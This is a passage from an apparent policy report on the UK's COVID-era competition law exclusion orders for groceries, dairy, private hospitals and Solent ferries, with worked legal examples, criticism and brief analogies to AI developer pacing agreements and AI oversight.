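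A retrospective clause extended the protection to agreements made from 1 March. For these, the 14 days ran from 28 March, when the order came into force, but only if the companies had already put the agreement into practice. Read literally, this left a gap, because if two supermarkets agreed on 5 March to share staff but did not start until April, their 14 days ran from 5 March and ended before the order came into force. A court would probably have tried to avoid such an odd result. The December order repeated the wording.

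The March order had no fixed end date. It applied during a "groceries supply disruption period", which would end after the Secretary of State decided that there was no longer significant disruption or a threat of it, and published a notice. The notice had to give at least 28 days' warning so that companies could wind down their cooperation.

### Two supermarkets ration pasta

Suppose two supermarket chains agreed on 30 March 2020 to sell each customer no more than three packets of dried pasta. Normally this would be legally risky, because competitors would be jointly limiting their sales.

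Under the order, both chains count as retailers because they supply groceries to the British public, and pasta is covered because it is food. Limiting purchases is on the list of qualifying activities. The chains want to make stocks last while people panic-buy because of the virus, which satisfies the purpose condition. The agreement restricts competition only in pasta, which is in short supply for the same reason. The chains have until 13 April to send the details to the Secretary of State. If they do, the Chapter I prohibition does not apply, and neither the CMA nor an unhappy customer can use it against them.

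Fairly small changes to the chains' agreement would take it outside the order. A joint limit on cigarettes would not qualify, because tobacco is not a grocery under the order. The pasta limit would not qualify either if the chains agreed to it to save money on restocking.

Suppose that, on the same call, a manager at one chain mentions a plan to raise the price of pasta by 10p the following week, and the manager at the other promises to match it. This is price-fixing, and the order did not protect it. The first manager's remark would have been a problem even without the reply, because the order ruled out sharing "any information regarding costs or pricing".

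Whether the three-packet limit stays protected is less clear. An activity qualified "insofar as" it did not involve sharing price information, which could mean that the rationing stays protected and only the discussion of prices is unlawful. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2020), written for the December order, supports this reading. The department wrote that an unlisted activity gets no protection "even if it is part of an agreement that includes qualifying activities", which implies that the listed activities keep theirs.

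But both orders also required that the agreement restrict competition only through qualifying activities. A single agreement to ration pasta and raise its price fails that test, so on a stricter reading the chains lose their protection for the rationing as well. A careful lawyer would have told them to assume the stricter reading and not discuss prices at all.

The restriction on sharing pricing information could be awkward in practice. A supermarket can slow sales of pasta by ending a two-for-one offer as well as by limiting packets per customer. Each chain could end its own offer but could not tell the other, because the offer is pricing information.

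### What the companies notified

The government first published the register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*, on 21 May 2020, almost eight weeks after the groceries order came into force. The order gave companies 14 days to report an agreement but set no deadline for telling the public about it. *CMA publishes register of competition law exclusion orders relating to COVID-19* (Colahan and Ghai, 2020) describes a page with links to each order and each notified agreement.

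The register lists 18 groceries agreements. The government added the last five, G14 to G18, after the register first appeared. Eighteen is a small number for such a large industry, although a single agreement could have many parties.

The companies that notified agreements were large retailers and wholesale distributors, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020). The order was open to businesses of any size, but small shops do not seem to have used it.

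The government learned from the notification rule that an agreement existed, but not much about what companies did under it. Companies did not have to keep minutes, report what information they had exchanged or say when they had stopped. The Office of Fair Trading had asked for much more in 2001, when it made access to the oil companies' planning meetings a condition of their exemption.

### The CMA's guidance and the case for an order

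On 25 March, two days before the minister signed the order, the CMA (2020) published guidance on cooperation in every industry, promising not to take enforcement action against temporary cooperation that met five conditions. The cooperation had to be a suitable and necessary way to prevent a shortage or keep supplies secure. It also had to serve a clear public interest, leave consumers better off, respond to a critical problem that the pandemic had caused, and stop once that problem no longer required it.

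The guidance also explained how the CMA would apply the four conditions of the section 9 exemption. Cooperation that got essential goods to the public would count as improving efficiency. Consumers would probably receive a fair share of the benefit if the cooperation prevented significant shortages. The CMA would judge whether a restriction was indispensable mainly by whether companies could reasonably consider it necessary in the short time they had. Finally, competition should continue wherever possible. Companies that had to share information about capacity, for instance, might still compete on price.

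The pasta limit seems to pass all four tests, provided the chains' agreement doesn't cover prices. If so, it would have been lawful in March 2020 even without the order.

*Feeding the nation in times of crisis*, a peer-reviewed article in the *Competition Law Journal*, takes a similar view of the order as a whole. It argues that the order's real value was in sparing companies the work of assessing whether an agreement was lawful, rather than in permitting unlawful behaviour. It also sees a political advantage in making ministers accountable for the effects on competitors and on different groups of consumers when they set competition law aside.

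The government was less confident that the law already allowed this cooperation. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy wrote that the cooperation "would ordinarily breach domestic competition rules". Its legality probably varies across the eight activities. Two supermarkets that lend each other staff during an outbreak do little harm to competition. If they agree which of them will supply which remote area, they come close to sharing out a market, so they would have more reason to want an order.

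An order also protects companies against damages claims from customers and competitors. The CMA warned that it could not protect businesses against such claims. A court might take its guidance into account but did not have to follow it. Companies relying on section 9 would have had to prove all four conditions, whereas under the order they needed to show only that they had kept to its terms.

Even so, the order could not fully protect the supermarkets, because European competition law still applied in the United Kingdom until the end of 2020. The CMA's guidance did not bind the European Commission. Under European law, the supermarkets had only a joint statement of 23 March, in which the network of European competition authorities said that necessary and temporary measures against shortages were unlikely to be a problem.

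The guidance was looser than the order on prices and stricter on the treatment of small rivals. The CMA objected to competitors exchanging future prices where the crisis did not make it necessary, which left some room for cases where it did, while the order allowed no exceptions. The CMA warned large retailers not to exclude smaller rivals from joint efforts. The order contained no such rule, so two big chains could compare their stocks daily and leave out small shops. But the Chapter II prohibition still applied, and the CMA noted that the crisis might give a business a dominant position. The CMA has since withdrawn the guidance.

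### Revocation in October 2020

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments had objected to clauses in the dairy order and the Welsh health order that let ministers end an exclusion by notice, and the groceries order contained an identical clause. The government therefore made an amending order on 2 September 2020 and laid it the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order 2020*. The amendment removed the clause, so only a further statutory instrument could end the exclusion.

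The same instrument ended the groceries exclusion on 8 October, about two weeks after the new wording took effect. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy had talked to the businesses concerned and concluded that the exceptional conditions had eased or soon would. It chose the date to coincide with the end of contracts to deliver essential groceries to "shielded people", whom the government had advised to stay at home because the virus was especially dangerous to them.

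The supermarkets had five weeks' notice to stop coordinating. In the spring, Bristows had warned them not to coordinate so closely that they would struggle to operate independently again after the exclusion ended. From 8 October, any rationing agreement still running had to be lawful without relying on the order.

### The December order

Ten weeks later, on 17 December, Scully signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020). The virus was still putting pressure on food supplies, and the Brexit transition period was due to end on 31 December. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy called the order a contingency measure, in case the two together caused shortages between Christmas and the end of March. The department again held no formal consultation, but it involved trade associations in the drafting to make sure the order was wide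 enough for the industry's needs.

| | March order | December order |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 28 March to 8 October 2020 | 11 January to 31 March 2021 |
| Covers agreements made from | 1 March 2020 | 17 December 2020 |
| Cause of the disruption | Must relate to coronavirus | Any cause |
| Activities for retailers and suppliers | Eight | The same eight, plus sharing information on groceries passing through ports |
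| Activities for logistics firms | Five | None |
| What companies had to report | Parties, nature, date and groceries | The same, plus the disruption they were trying to prevent or reduce |
| How it was to end | Originally by ministerial notice | On a fixed date, or earlier by revocation |

The December order was tighter than the March order in most ways. It had a fixed end date, which avoided the committee's objection to ministerial notices, and logistics firms could no longer use it to cooperate with each other. But its purpose condition was looser because it no longer mentioned coronavirus or any other cause. The department had the virus and Brexit in mind, but the wording would also have protected supermarkets that cooperated because of heavy snow or a strike. Companies did at least have a new duty to describe the disruption.

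In December the minister was also acting on a forecast. The shelves were already empty in March, but this time the department wrote only that the end of the transition period "could" cause further disruption. Ministers evidently thought a serious risk over the following three months was enough for "exceptional and compelling reasons", though no court tested that view.

The department was franker this time about the effect on small shops. It accepted that larger retailers could gain an advantage by sharing information that smaller ones did not have, and that the advantage might last after the order expired. But it said that companies still could not discuss costs or prices, and that small retailers could make and notify their own agreements. The second point is rather weak, because corner shops that made an agreement still would not learn what the big chains knew about each other's stocks.

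Supermarkets may never have used the December order. The register has a separate heading for each of the other coronavirus exclusion orders but none for this one, which suggests that nobody notified an agreement under it. The order could still have been useful, since its purpose was to let companies react quickly if shortages came.

Parliament's scrutiny found one, probably minor, fault in the groceries order. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *40th Report* (2021), published on 12 February, drew attention to five instruments, including the groceries order, which according to the UK Parliament entry "fails to comply with proper legislative practice". The likely cause was a footnote that gave only a web address for the government document the order used to define critical workers. A correction slip to *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2021),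 issued the same month, added a postal address for requesting paper copies but did not change what supermarkets were allowed to do.

The order expired on 31 March 2021. *The Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021* (2021) formally revoked it on 29 July, along with the health and ferry orders, which were still in force. Revoking the groceries order had no practical effect, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations)* (2021) describes it as being "for completeness". A member of the House of Lords tabled a motion objecting to the revocation order. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021* records that the motion was withdrawn on 1 November.

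## The dairy order of 2020

Dairy farmers had too much milk in spring 2020, while supermarkets were running short of food. Pubs, cafés and restaurants closed on 20 March, and by 8 April their orders had fallen by 70 to 80 per cent, according to a farmers' association cited in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *COVID-19 and food supply* (2020). That left about 1 million litres of milk a day without a buyer.

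The loss was a small share of the more than 40 million litres British farms were producing each day, but it fell very unevenly across farms. Farmers usually sell their milk under contract to one processor, and a processor typically supplies one kind of customer. A farm whose milk went to supermarkets could carry on much as before, while one that supplied coffee shops might have no outlet.

Processors could not easily turn the surplus into products that keep. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus)* (2020) explains that people drink half of the country's milk fresh, so the industry had limited capacity to make butter or milk powder. Staff were off sick or isolating. The "spring flush", when cows give about 12 per cent more milk than their yearly average, was also about to start.

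Agriland, a farming news site, reported that in early April the processor Müller asked its suppliers to cut output by 3 per cent, and several farmers dumped milk that another processor, Freshways, could not collect. On the spot market, where traders sell milk that is not under contract, some quotes fell as low as 5p a litre.

The March groceries order helped a little. It let dairy firms that did not normally supply supermarkets start doing so, according to Defra's *Challenges in the dairy supply chain* (2020). But that order was for agreements to protect shoppers' supplies, so it did not fit an agreement about unwanted milk well. On 17 April the government promised the dairy industry its own order. Paul Scully signed it on 30 April, and it came into force on 2 May.

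### Who could cooperate, and on what

*The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) lifted the Chapter I prohibition for agreements between "dairy produce suppliers". These were farmers, processors and anyone else who bought and sold milk products between the farm and the consumer. The order defined milk as cow's milk, so goat and sheep farmers could not use it.

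Suppliers could cooperate on eight qualifying activities, which the order divides into two groups. The purpose of an agreement in the first group had to be to use processing, transport and storage capacity as efficiently as possible and to avoid throwing milk away. The activities were:

- sharing information on surplus milk, stock levels and total customer demand;
- sharing information on spare capacity for processing, storing and drying milk;
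- sharing staff, or bringing in workers from other industries;
- sharing facilities, or coordinating the use of new ones;
- coordinating the processing and storage of surplus milk; and
- sharing information about the services of logistics firms.

The second group had only two activities: coordinating a temporary reduction in milk production, and sharing information on the best ways to dispose of surplus milk. These had to be done to avoid dumping milk or to limit the environmental damage from dumping.

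Logistics firms could make their own agreements to share staff or facilities, and to exchange information about available workers and delivery vehicles. Firms that maintained processing equipment counted as logistics firms for this purpose.

The order had the same safeguards as the groceries order: a ban on sharing cost or price information, a 14-day notification rule and a public register. Its retrospective clause covered agreements made from 1 April. The 14 days for these agreements always ran from 2 May, which avoided the gap in the groceries order for companies that had agreed early but not yet started. The order was to expire after three months, at the end of 1 August, unless the Secretary of State ended the exclusion sooner by publishing a notice.

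### Permission to produce less

The order let competitors agree to cut output. It lists "coordination as regards the temporary reduction of milk production" as a qualifying activity, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy wrote that farmers might need to agree on how to reduce production most efficiently. The law firm RPC read the clause the same way.

It is unusual for competition law to allow this, because rivals who jointly hold back supply can push up prices without ever discussing them. Section 2 of the Competition Act gives limiting production as an example of what it bans. Morgan Lewis (2020), another law firm, lists limiting output alongside price-fixing as conduct for which individuals can go to prison for up to five years. Companies risk fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The dairy order is the closest pandemic precedent for a pacing agreement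 between AI developers, which would also involve rivals agreeing to produce less.

The permission covered only temporary cuts that did not last beyond the period of disruption. Suppliers could not use it with the object of driving a competitor out of the market. It applied only to milk, which the order defines separately from butter, cheese and other products, so two creameries could not have relied on it to make less cheddar.

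But the order did not cap the size of the cut or require it to match the surplus, and nobody had to approve the cut in advance. The protection for competitors was also fairly weak because it depended on the parties' intent. It would not have helped a small farm that went out of business because of a cut its neighbours had agreed in good faith.

The department argued that consumers would lose nothing from the order. Shop prices were unlikely to fall without it, the department wrote, because farmers would have thrown the surplus away rather than sell it cheaply. It also expected that helping farms survive would prevent a shortage and higher prices once cafés reopened.

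The first argument holds for milk that farmers would have poured away, but much of the surplus reached buyers. In April wholesale cream prices fell by 30 per cent and butter prices by 18 per cent. A large joint cut in production could have deprived a bakery or ready-meal maker of those savings, but such a cut was unlikely, because the main method was to change what the cows ate, and the department called the effects "marginal".

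European competition law still applied, but it was less of a problem for dairy farmers than for supermarkets. Morgan Lewis noted that the European Commission had adopted its own temporary measure, which let producers plan milk production together until November 2020.

### Two processors share out a surplus

Suppose two processors buy all the milk in a region (the figures here are invented). North Dairy takes 600,000 litres a day from 150 farms, and South Dairy takes 400,000 litres a day from 100 farms. When the cafés close, North loses sales of 60,000 litres a day and South loses 10,000, leaving a surplus of 70,000 litres a day. South has a butter plant that could take another 40,000 litres a day. That leaves 30,000 litres a day, or 3 per cent of production, that neither processor can use or sell.

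The processors and farmers agree to cut every farm's production by 3 per cent. North then receives 582,000 litres and sells 540,000, so it sends the other 42,000 to South. South receives 388,000 litres from its own farms but has customers for 390,000. It uses 2,000 of North's litres to fill the gap and turns the remaining 40,000 into butter. Nobody dumps any milk, and North's farmers do not bear the whole loss just because their processor supplied more cafés.

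| Step | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| The processors compare their surplus milk and spare capacity | Yes |
| South processes North's surplus | Yes, but not any discussion of what South will pay for it |
| Every farm cuts production by 3 per cent to avoid dumping milk | Yes, until 1 August at the latest |
| Farms that cannot cut pay others to cut more, at a rate based on their costs | No, because they would have to share cost information |
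| The processors agree on the price they will pay farmers | No, because this is price-fixing |
| Every farm cuts by 10 per cent to make milk dearer | No, because the aim is no longer to avoid waste |
| The parties arrange the cuts so that a smaller rival has to close | No, because the object is to exclude a competitor |

The two processors could still negotiate an ordinary sale of North's surplus, even though the order does not cover discussing its price, because a seller and a buyer can normally agree a price without breaking the ban. They would have to be careful not to discuss what they charged their other customers.

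The parties would also be wise to make two agreements rather than one. Sharing the butter plant is in the first group of activities and cutting production is in the second. Under the order, an agreement on activities in one group could not restrict competition through anything outside that group. On a strict reading, a single agreement to do both would fail the conditions for each group. The parties would then have 14 days to report both agreements. If the farmers were parties to the production cut, the report would have to name all 250 of them.

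### What the industry did with the permission

Nobody seems to have used the power to agree a cut in production. The government's register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*, lists only two dairy agreements. Dairy UK, the processors' trade association, notified both, and they covered three surveys of surplus milk and spare capacity.

Dairy UK refused to start without legal cover (Dairy UK, 2020). On 21 April an official at Defra, the food and farming department, confirmed by email that the order was not yet law but would apply retrospectively, and that "you should consider the changes to be effective now". Dairy UK sent out the first survey three days later. One member of staff processed the replies, and the industry saw only anonymised totals. If a company expected to dump milk, Dairy UK could give it the names of companies with spare capacity, but not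 how much they had.

Dairy UK's chairman told processors in a letter that the survey data was also part of a dossier to justify financial support from the Treasury.

The first results were much better than people had feared. The 32 companies that replied handled about 11.3 billion of the roughly 14.5 billion litres of milk the country produces each year. Very few of them expected to dump any milk, and spare capacity elsewhere far exceeded the amount they expected to dump. Dairy UK and the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a body funded by a levy on farmers and others in the food chain, told Defra on 27 April that they expected "no systemic industry wide problem" over the spring peak.

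The minister signed the order three days later. The timing makes the case for the order look weaker than the department's account suggests, at least for the power to cut production. The surplus had been worst in early April, when shoppers who had stocked up on milk briefly stopped buying it. But the spring peak in production was still to come, so a minister could reasonably have wanted the order in case the surplus grew again.

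Milk production had also begun to slow without any notified agreement between rivals. About 40 per cent of the companies in the first survey reported measures to reduce it. Some asked their farmers to produce less. Others already paid a separate "B price" for part of each farmer's milk, which followed the market for products such as butter. When that market fell, so did the B price, and farmers had less reason to produce the extra milk. In the week to 19 April national production rose by only 0.5 per cent, compared with a normal increase of more than 1 per cent. AHDB warned against reading too much into one week, especially as the weather had been dry.

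A processor can take steps like these with its own suppliers without consulting its competitors, so they did not depend on the order. They were still expensive for farmers. AHDB estimated that a farmer lost over 18p of income for each litre not produced, even after savings, because many of the farm's costs stayed the same.

Dairy UK may have missed the deadlines for reporting its first two surveys. It had until 16 May to report anything agreed before the order came into force, and until 20 May to report the second survey, which it ran on 6 May. Its notification is dated 22 May. Unless it had already sent the details to the government in another form, the order did not protect those surveys. Any lack of protection probably did little harm, because a trade association that circulates anonymous totals runs a fairly low risk of breaking the ban.

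### Criticism and expiry

Tom Hind, an AHDB executive, told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that "the main benefit" of relaxing the law had been data sharing. The Tenant Farmers Association complained that Dairy UK and AHDB seemed more interested in turning milk into powder, butter and cheese for storage than in finding people to drink it. It warned that these stocks would depress the market when demand recovered, and wanted the government to buy the surplus for food banks and shelters instead.

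The order could do little about farmers' biggest loss, the fall in the price of milk, because it did not allow suppliers to discuss prices. By late April farmers had lost only about 1 million litres to missed collections, or roughly one litre in every thousand they produced. But AHDB put the total cost to British dairy farmers between April and June at £41 million, and more than half of them had taken a price cut.

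Farmers' groups therefore argued more about money. In *Government support for dairy sector scrutinised through EFRA inquiry*, the NFU thanks ministers for relaxing competition law but criticises the Dairy Response Fund, a support scheme announced in June, as too small and too late. The Dairy Site's *RABDF identifies shortfalls in government's EFRA evidence call* (2020) reports that the fund shut out some of the worst-affected farmers, who could not prove how much milk they had thrown away.

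By the end of May the spring peak had passed. Dairy UK (2020) reported in its second notification, dated 29 May, that no company in its third survey expected to dump milk, and that processors would have room for at least 1.6 million extra litres a day throughout June. It concluded that the government could now withdraw the order.

Ministers let the order run for its full three months anyway. They may have thought the disruption was not over, since pubs and restaurants in England did not reopen until July. Ending the exclusion early by notice would also have been awkward, because the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments had questioned on 5 June whether the Act allowed this. The order expired at the end of 1 August, and the government formally revoked it in September.

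An MP tabled a motion against the order on 8 June, three days after the committee's report, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*. The motion lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2021, almost nine months after the order expired.

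## The health services and Solent ferry orders of 2020

Paul Scully signed two other exclusion orders at the same time as the first groceries order. One let private hospitals in England coordinate with each other and with the NHS. The other let the companies that run ferries and hovercraft across the Solent to the Isle of Wight plan their services together. He signed a third order, for hospitals in Wales, three weeks later. Public bodies were much more involved in this coordination than they had been with supermarkets. The NHS was the hospitals' customer and negotiated with them as a group, while the Isle of Wight council's transport board brought the ferry companies together.

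### Why private hospitals needed to coordinate

In March 2020 the NHS expected to need many more beds and staff for Covid and other patients. On 21 March NHS England, which commissions health services, announced a deal to buy the entire capacity of 200 private hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *New data shows some private hospitals treated few inpatients*, the deal covered 8,000 beds, 1,200 ventilators, 700 doctors and 10,000 nurses. NHS England agreed to pay almost all of the hospitals' operating costs, however many patients it sent them.

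The hospitals belonged to more than two dozen companies. To use them as a single pool, the NHS needed to know which hospitals had free beds and operating theatres, and the companies had to be able to lend each other nurses and equipment. They might also have to divide up the work, for example with one hospital in a town staying free of infection and doing cancer surgery while its competitor took other patients. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998* (2020) for the England order accepts that competition law would ordinarily treat such arrangements as anti-competitive.

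The companies had started coordinating before the order was made. The industry's trade body, the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020), later notified an agreement of 12 March in which it, its members and NHS England committed to settling the terms of the hospitals' work collectively. When most of an industry negotiates jointly with one customer, it can look like a sellers' cartel, even if the customer is happy with it. The order applied retrospectively from 1 March, so it could cover this agreement.

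### Who could agree, and on what

The order for England, *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2020), lifted the Chapter I prohibition for agreements between NHS England and private providers or their trade association. It also covered agreements between other NHS bodies and private providers, and agreements among private providers alone. A provider had to be doing some work for the NHS, so a clinic with only private patients could not use the order. There were five qualifying activities:

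- sharing information about capacity, including staff and facilities;
- coordinating where staff worked;
- sharing or lending facilities, which included equipment and vehicles;
- buying goods and services jointly; and
- deciding which provider would do which work, or cover which area.

The last activity expressly included agreements to "limit or expand" the services a provider offered. Competing hospitals could therefore agree that one of them would stop doing hip replacements.

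Each agreement had to be intended to help the NHS cope with the effects of coronavirus on patients in England, but it did not need NHS approval. Two hospital companies could make an agreement without an NHS body taking part, as long as they notified the Secretary of State. In practice, NHS England was a party to the main agreements.

The order did not protect any activity that involved private providers sharing cost or price information with each other. They could still give that information to the NHS, and had to, because NHS England had promised to pay their costs and needed to check them. NHS England employed the accountancy firm KPMG to examine the companies' books, at a cost of £11 million according to *Smoke and Mirrors*, an article from the health policy think tank CHPI. The NHS could therefore see every company's costs without the companies sharing them with each other.

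This design works only if the NHS, as the customer, keeps the figures to itself. The government's memorandum refers to a ban on "direct sharing", but the word "direct" is not in the order, and a court might well decide that hospitals had shared their costs if the NHS passed them on. There was good reason to be strict about prices in this industry, because earlier in 2020 the CMA had fined a private hospital group £1.2 million for facilitating price-fixing by eye consultants. The CMA reminded the industry of the fine that September in *Private healthcare professionals and competition rules* (2020).

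The order for Wales, *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in Wales) (Coronavirus)* (2020), lists the same five activities and has the same rule on prices. It differs mostly in the arrangements for public bodies. The customer was the Welsh Health Specialised Services Committee, a joint committee of local health boards, which made separate contracts with different companies. Any Welsh NHS body could make an agreement with a providers' association, whereas in England only NHS England could. The order came into force on 21 April but applied retrospectively from 1 March. The government seems to have adapted the English paperwork hastily, because the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998* (2020) for the Welsh order includes a promise to keep under review the disruption to patients "in England".

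### How much of the capacity the NHS used

Private hospitals treated very few Covid patients. On 12 April 2020, at the peak of the first wave, NHS hospitals in England had 18,921 inpatients with Covid and the private hospitals under contract had 52, according to BMJ Group. CHPI's *For Whose Benefit?* found that private hospitals had no more than 78 on any day of the contract.

The health department replied that the main aim had been to treat other patients, including people with cancer. A spokesperson told The Independent that the deal had provided about 2 million consultations, tests, operations and chemotherapy sessions by the end of 2020. That is a fair answer on the Covid figures, but the private hospitals also did much less of their ordinary NHS work, carrying out 291,000 planned procedures for NHS patients during the contract, compared with 526,000 in the year before the pandemic. The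 pandemic disrupted care everywhere, but CHPI found that NHS-funded work fell much further in private hospitals than in the NHS's own. Documents leaked to the health service magazine HSJ showed that the NHS left two-thirds of the capacity it had bought unused over the summer, while waits for operations grew. Insiders blamed confusion over the contracts.

The cost took a long time to establish. HSJ estimated about £400 million a month from public contract notices, but payment records later showed an average of £155 million a month in May and June 2020. CHPI's *The devil is in the detail* (2023) puts the total for the first year at £2.05 billion, or £628 for each appointment, test or treatment. Two-thirds of these were outpatient appointments, for which the standard NHS price in 2022 averaged £226 for a first visit and £109 for a follow-up. One company received £8 million for 371 treatments.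 CHPI calls the £628 average crude and could not validate the activity data.

These figures are about the contract and don't isolate the effect of the exclusion order. The hospitals might have been even less useful if they had been unable to share staff. The government's assessment doesn't isolate the order's effect either. Its memorandum does not consider what the deal would cost, because the order did not commission any services or set any financial terms.

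### The NHS as customer and supervisor

The NHS agreed to terms that gave private hospitals a reason to treat non-NHS patients, although it should have been good at policing them. Any customer has a motive to police a group of sellers, because it pays the bill if they exploit their position. The NHS also had unusual leverage, because ministers had emergency powers to direct private hospitals that refused to help.

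On 22 April 2020 the companies and NHS England agreed a process for using spare capacity to treat urgent private patients, according to a notification from the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020). Because the NHS was already paying the running costs, hospitals could keep only 15 per cent of their net revenue from each private patient and had to hand over the rest. From 1 July they could keep 30 per cent if they met a target for private work, and 40 per cent if they met a higher one. The targets were not hard to meet, because the companies measured their progress against June, when they had few private patients. The NHS also accepted limits on its own share of the capacity. CHPI puts these limits at 75 per cent in much of England and 60 per cent inside the M25, the motorway around London.

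This made sense because the NHS needed value for money while it was paying all the operating costs, as the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020) explained when notifying the new terms in October. Putting a private patient in a bed that would otherwise be empty recovered some of the money. But average monthly payments fell only from £155 million to £139 million over the summer, and the NHS had less room for its own patients. CHPI thinks the new terms probably explain why private hospitals treated so few NHS patients that year. They can't be the whole explanation, because the hospitals were already treating few NHS patients in the spring.

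In January 2021, with London's hospitals overwhelmed, senior NHS doctors had to ask their consultants to stop doing private work. By then, a new contract paid private hospitals for each procedure rather than for their whole capacity. NHS England could still demand all their capacity in a surge, but CHPI could not establish whether it did.

Parliament struggled to supervise the deal. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, complained that NHS England "would not provide even a rough estimate of costs" despite its right to see the companies' books, according to CHPI's *Smoke and Mirrors*. Ministers had promised that the companies would make no profit. CHPI eventually obtained contracts through freedom of information requests, with the financial details blacked out, and found no clause in them forbidding profit. In May 2023 it wrote that nobody else had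 tried to assess whether the contracts were good value, and it asked the National Audit Office and the committee to do so. The order did not require companies to report what the NHS was paying, so the public register of agreements was little help.

The NHS's involvement made the exclusion safer by giving the cooperation a public purpose and making it unnecessary for competing hospitals to see each other's costs. But it also shifted risk to taxpayers, who paid for empty beds, and to NHS patients, who lost out when the NHS tried to reduce its bill. A supervisor that also needs something from the companies it supervises has mixed motives. The UK AI Security Institute could have the same problem if it supervised developers while relying on them for access to their models.

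The government reused the design in 2022, but this time a separate control on spending worked better. In January NHS England's chief executive, Amanda Pritchard, would not approve a new deal with the private hospitals on her own authority. Keeping them on standby alone would cost £75 million to £95 million a month, and she warned that they could staff only 2,000 to 3,000 of their 5,600 beds. She asked the health secretary, Sajid Javid, for a ministerial direction, a formal instruction to go ahead despite an official's concerns about the spending. He gave it, but her doubts were now public and he was responsible for the decision. The exclusion order, *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2022), came later and added no control on cost. It was in force only from 9 to 31 March, although it protected agreements made since 7 December.

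### Lifeline ferries to the Isle of Wight

Hovertravel, Red Funnel and Wightlink carry passengers and freight between the Isle of Wight and the mainland. The pandemic sharply reduced demand, and the companies expected many staff to be ill or isolating. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus)* (2020) warns of a significant risk that they would be unable to maintain "lifeline services", such as bringing in medical supplies and taking islanders to mainland hospitals. If each company had cut its timetable without talking to the others, they might all have cancelled the same sailings.

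*The Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* let the Solent ferry companies coordinate their timetables and routes and share labour or facilities such as moorings, but not information about costs or prices. It applied retrospectively from 16 March. The order named the companies it protected, listing five by their registration numbers because two of the businesses had more than one company. Anyone could see who was covered, but a new ferry company could not have joined unless the minister changed the order.

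In a market this small, the ban on discussing prices is a fairly weak safeguard. If three operators divide up the routes, each can raise its fares without consulting the others, because passengers have no alternative. Islanders would then have had to rely on the Chapter II prohibition, which the order left in force.

The council's transport board arranged the companies' agreement, although the order did not require a public body to take part. The Isle of Wight Transport Infrastructure Board's *Cross Solent Transport Disruption* (2021), a letter notifying the government of an updated version of the agreement, sets out a minimum timetable. Red Funnel's fast passenger boats had no guaranteed departure from the island between 8.55 a.m. and 4.55 p.m., but its car ferries ran throughout the day. The board planned to discuss the agreement with the operators every month. This gave islanders some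 protection against losing their services, but the board's stated objectives covered supplies, key workers, hospital patients and emergencies, and did not mention fares.

The board also did not keep the agreement within the terms of the order. The operators promised to accept each other's tickets if a service failed for any reason, including bad weather and strikes, but the order covered only disruption related to coronavirus. They also planned to agree "commercial terms" for the tickets, which would be hard to do without discussing prices. Helping passengers stranded by a storm may well be lawful, but the companies would have needed to rely on something other than the order, such as the section 9 exemption.

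The operators' notification letter does not give the date of the updated agreement, which the order required. The letter is dated 12 February 2021, but the Department for Transport had had the timetable since November 2020. If the operators made the new agreement that November, they missed the 14-day deadline by about two months or more, and the order did not protect the agreement.

The Solent and England orders lasted 16 months, until 29 July 2021, and the Welsh order lasted 15. The government had expected all three to last less than a year, and gave that as its reason for not preparing a full impact assessment. None of the orders required it to prepare one if they lasted longer.

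## The Premier League broadcasting order of 2021

In October 2021 Paul Scully signed an exclusion order that let the Premier League, the top division of English men's football, renew its British television contracts without inviting other bids. The League had asked for the order and promised money for the rest of the game in return. It wanted to avoid selling its rights in a bad year, unlike the supermarkets and ferry companies covered by earlier orders, which had needed to cooperate to keep essential services running.

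### How the League sells its matches

The League's 20 clubs sell their television rights jointly instead of competing to sell their own home matches, which may break the Chapter I prohibition. The European Commission investigated, and in 2006 the League gave it binding commitments, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights)* (2021). The League agreed to divide the rights into balanced packages, tender them every three years and never let one company hold them all. These commitments expired in 2013, but the League kept to them voluntarily. The clubs still sell jointly under this system, but the regular tenders give other broadcasters a chance to outbid the current ones.

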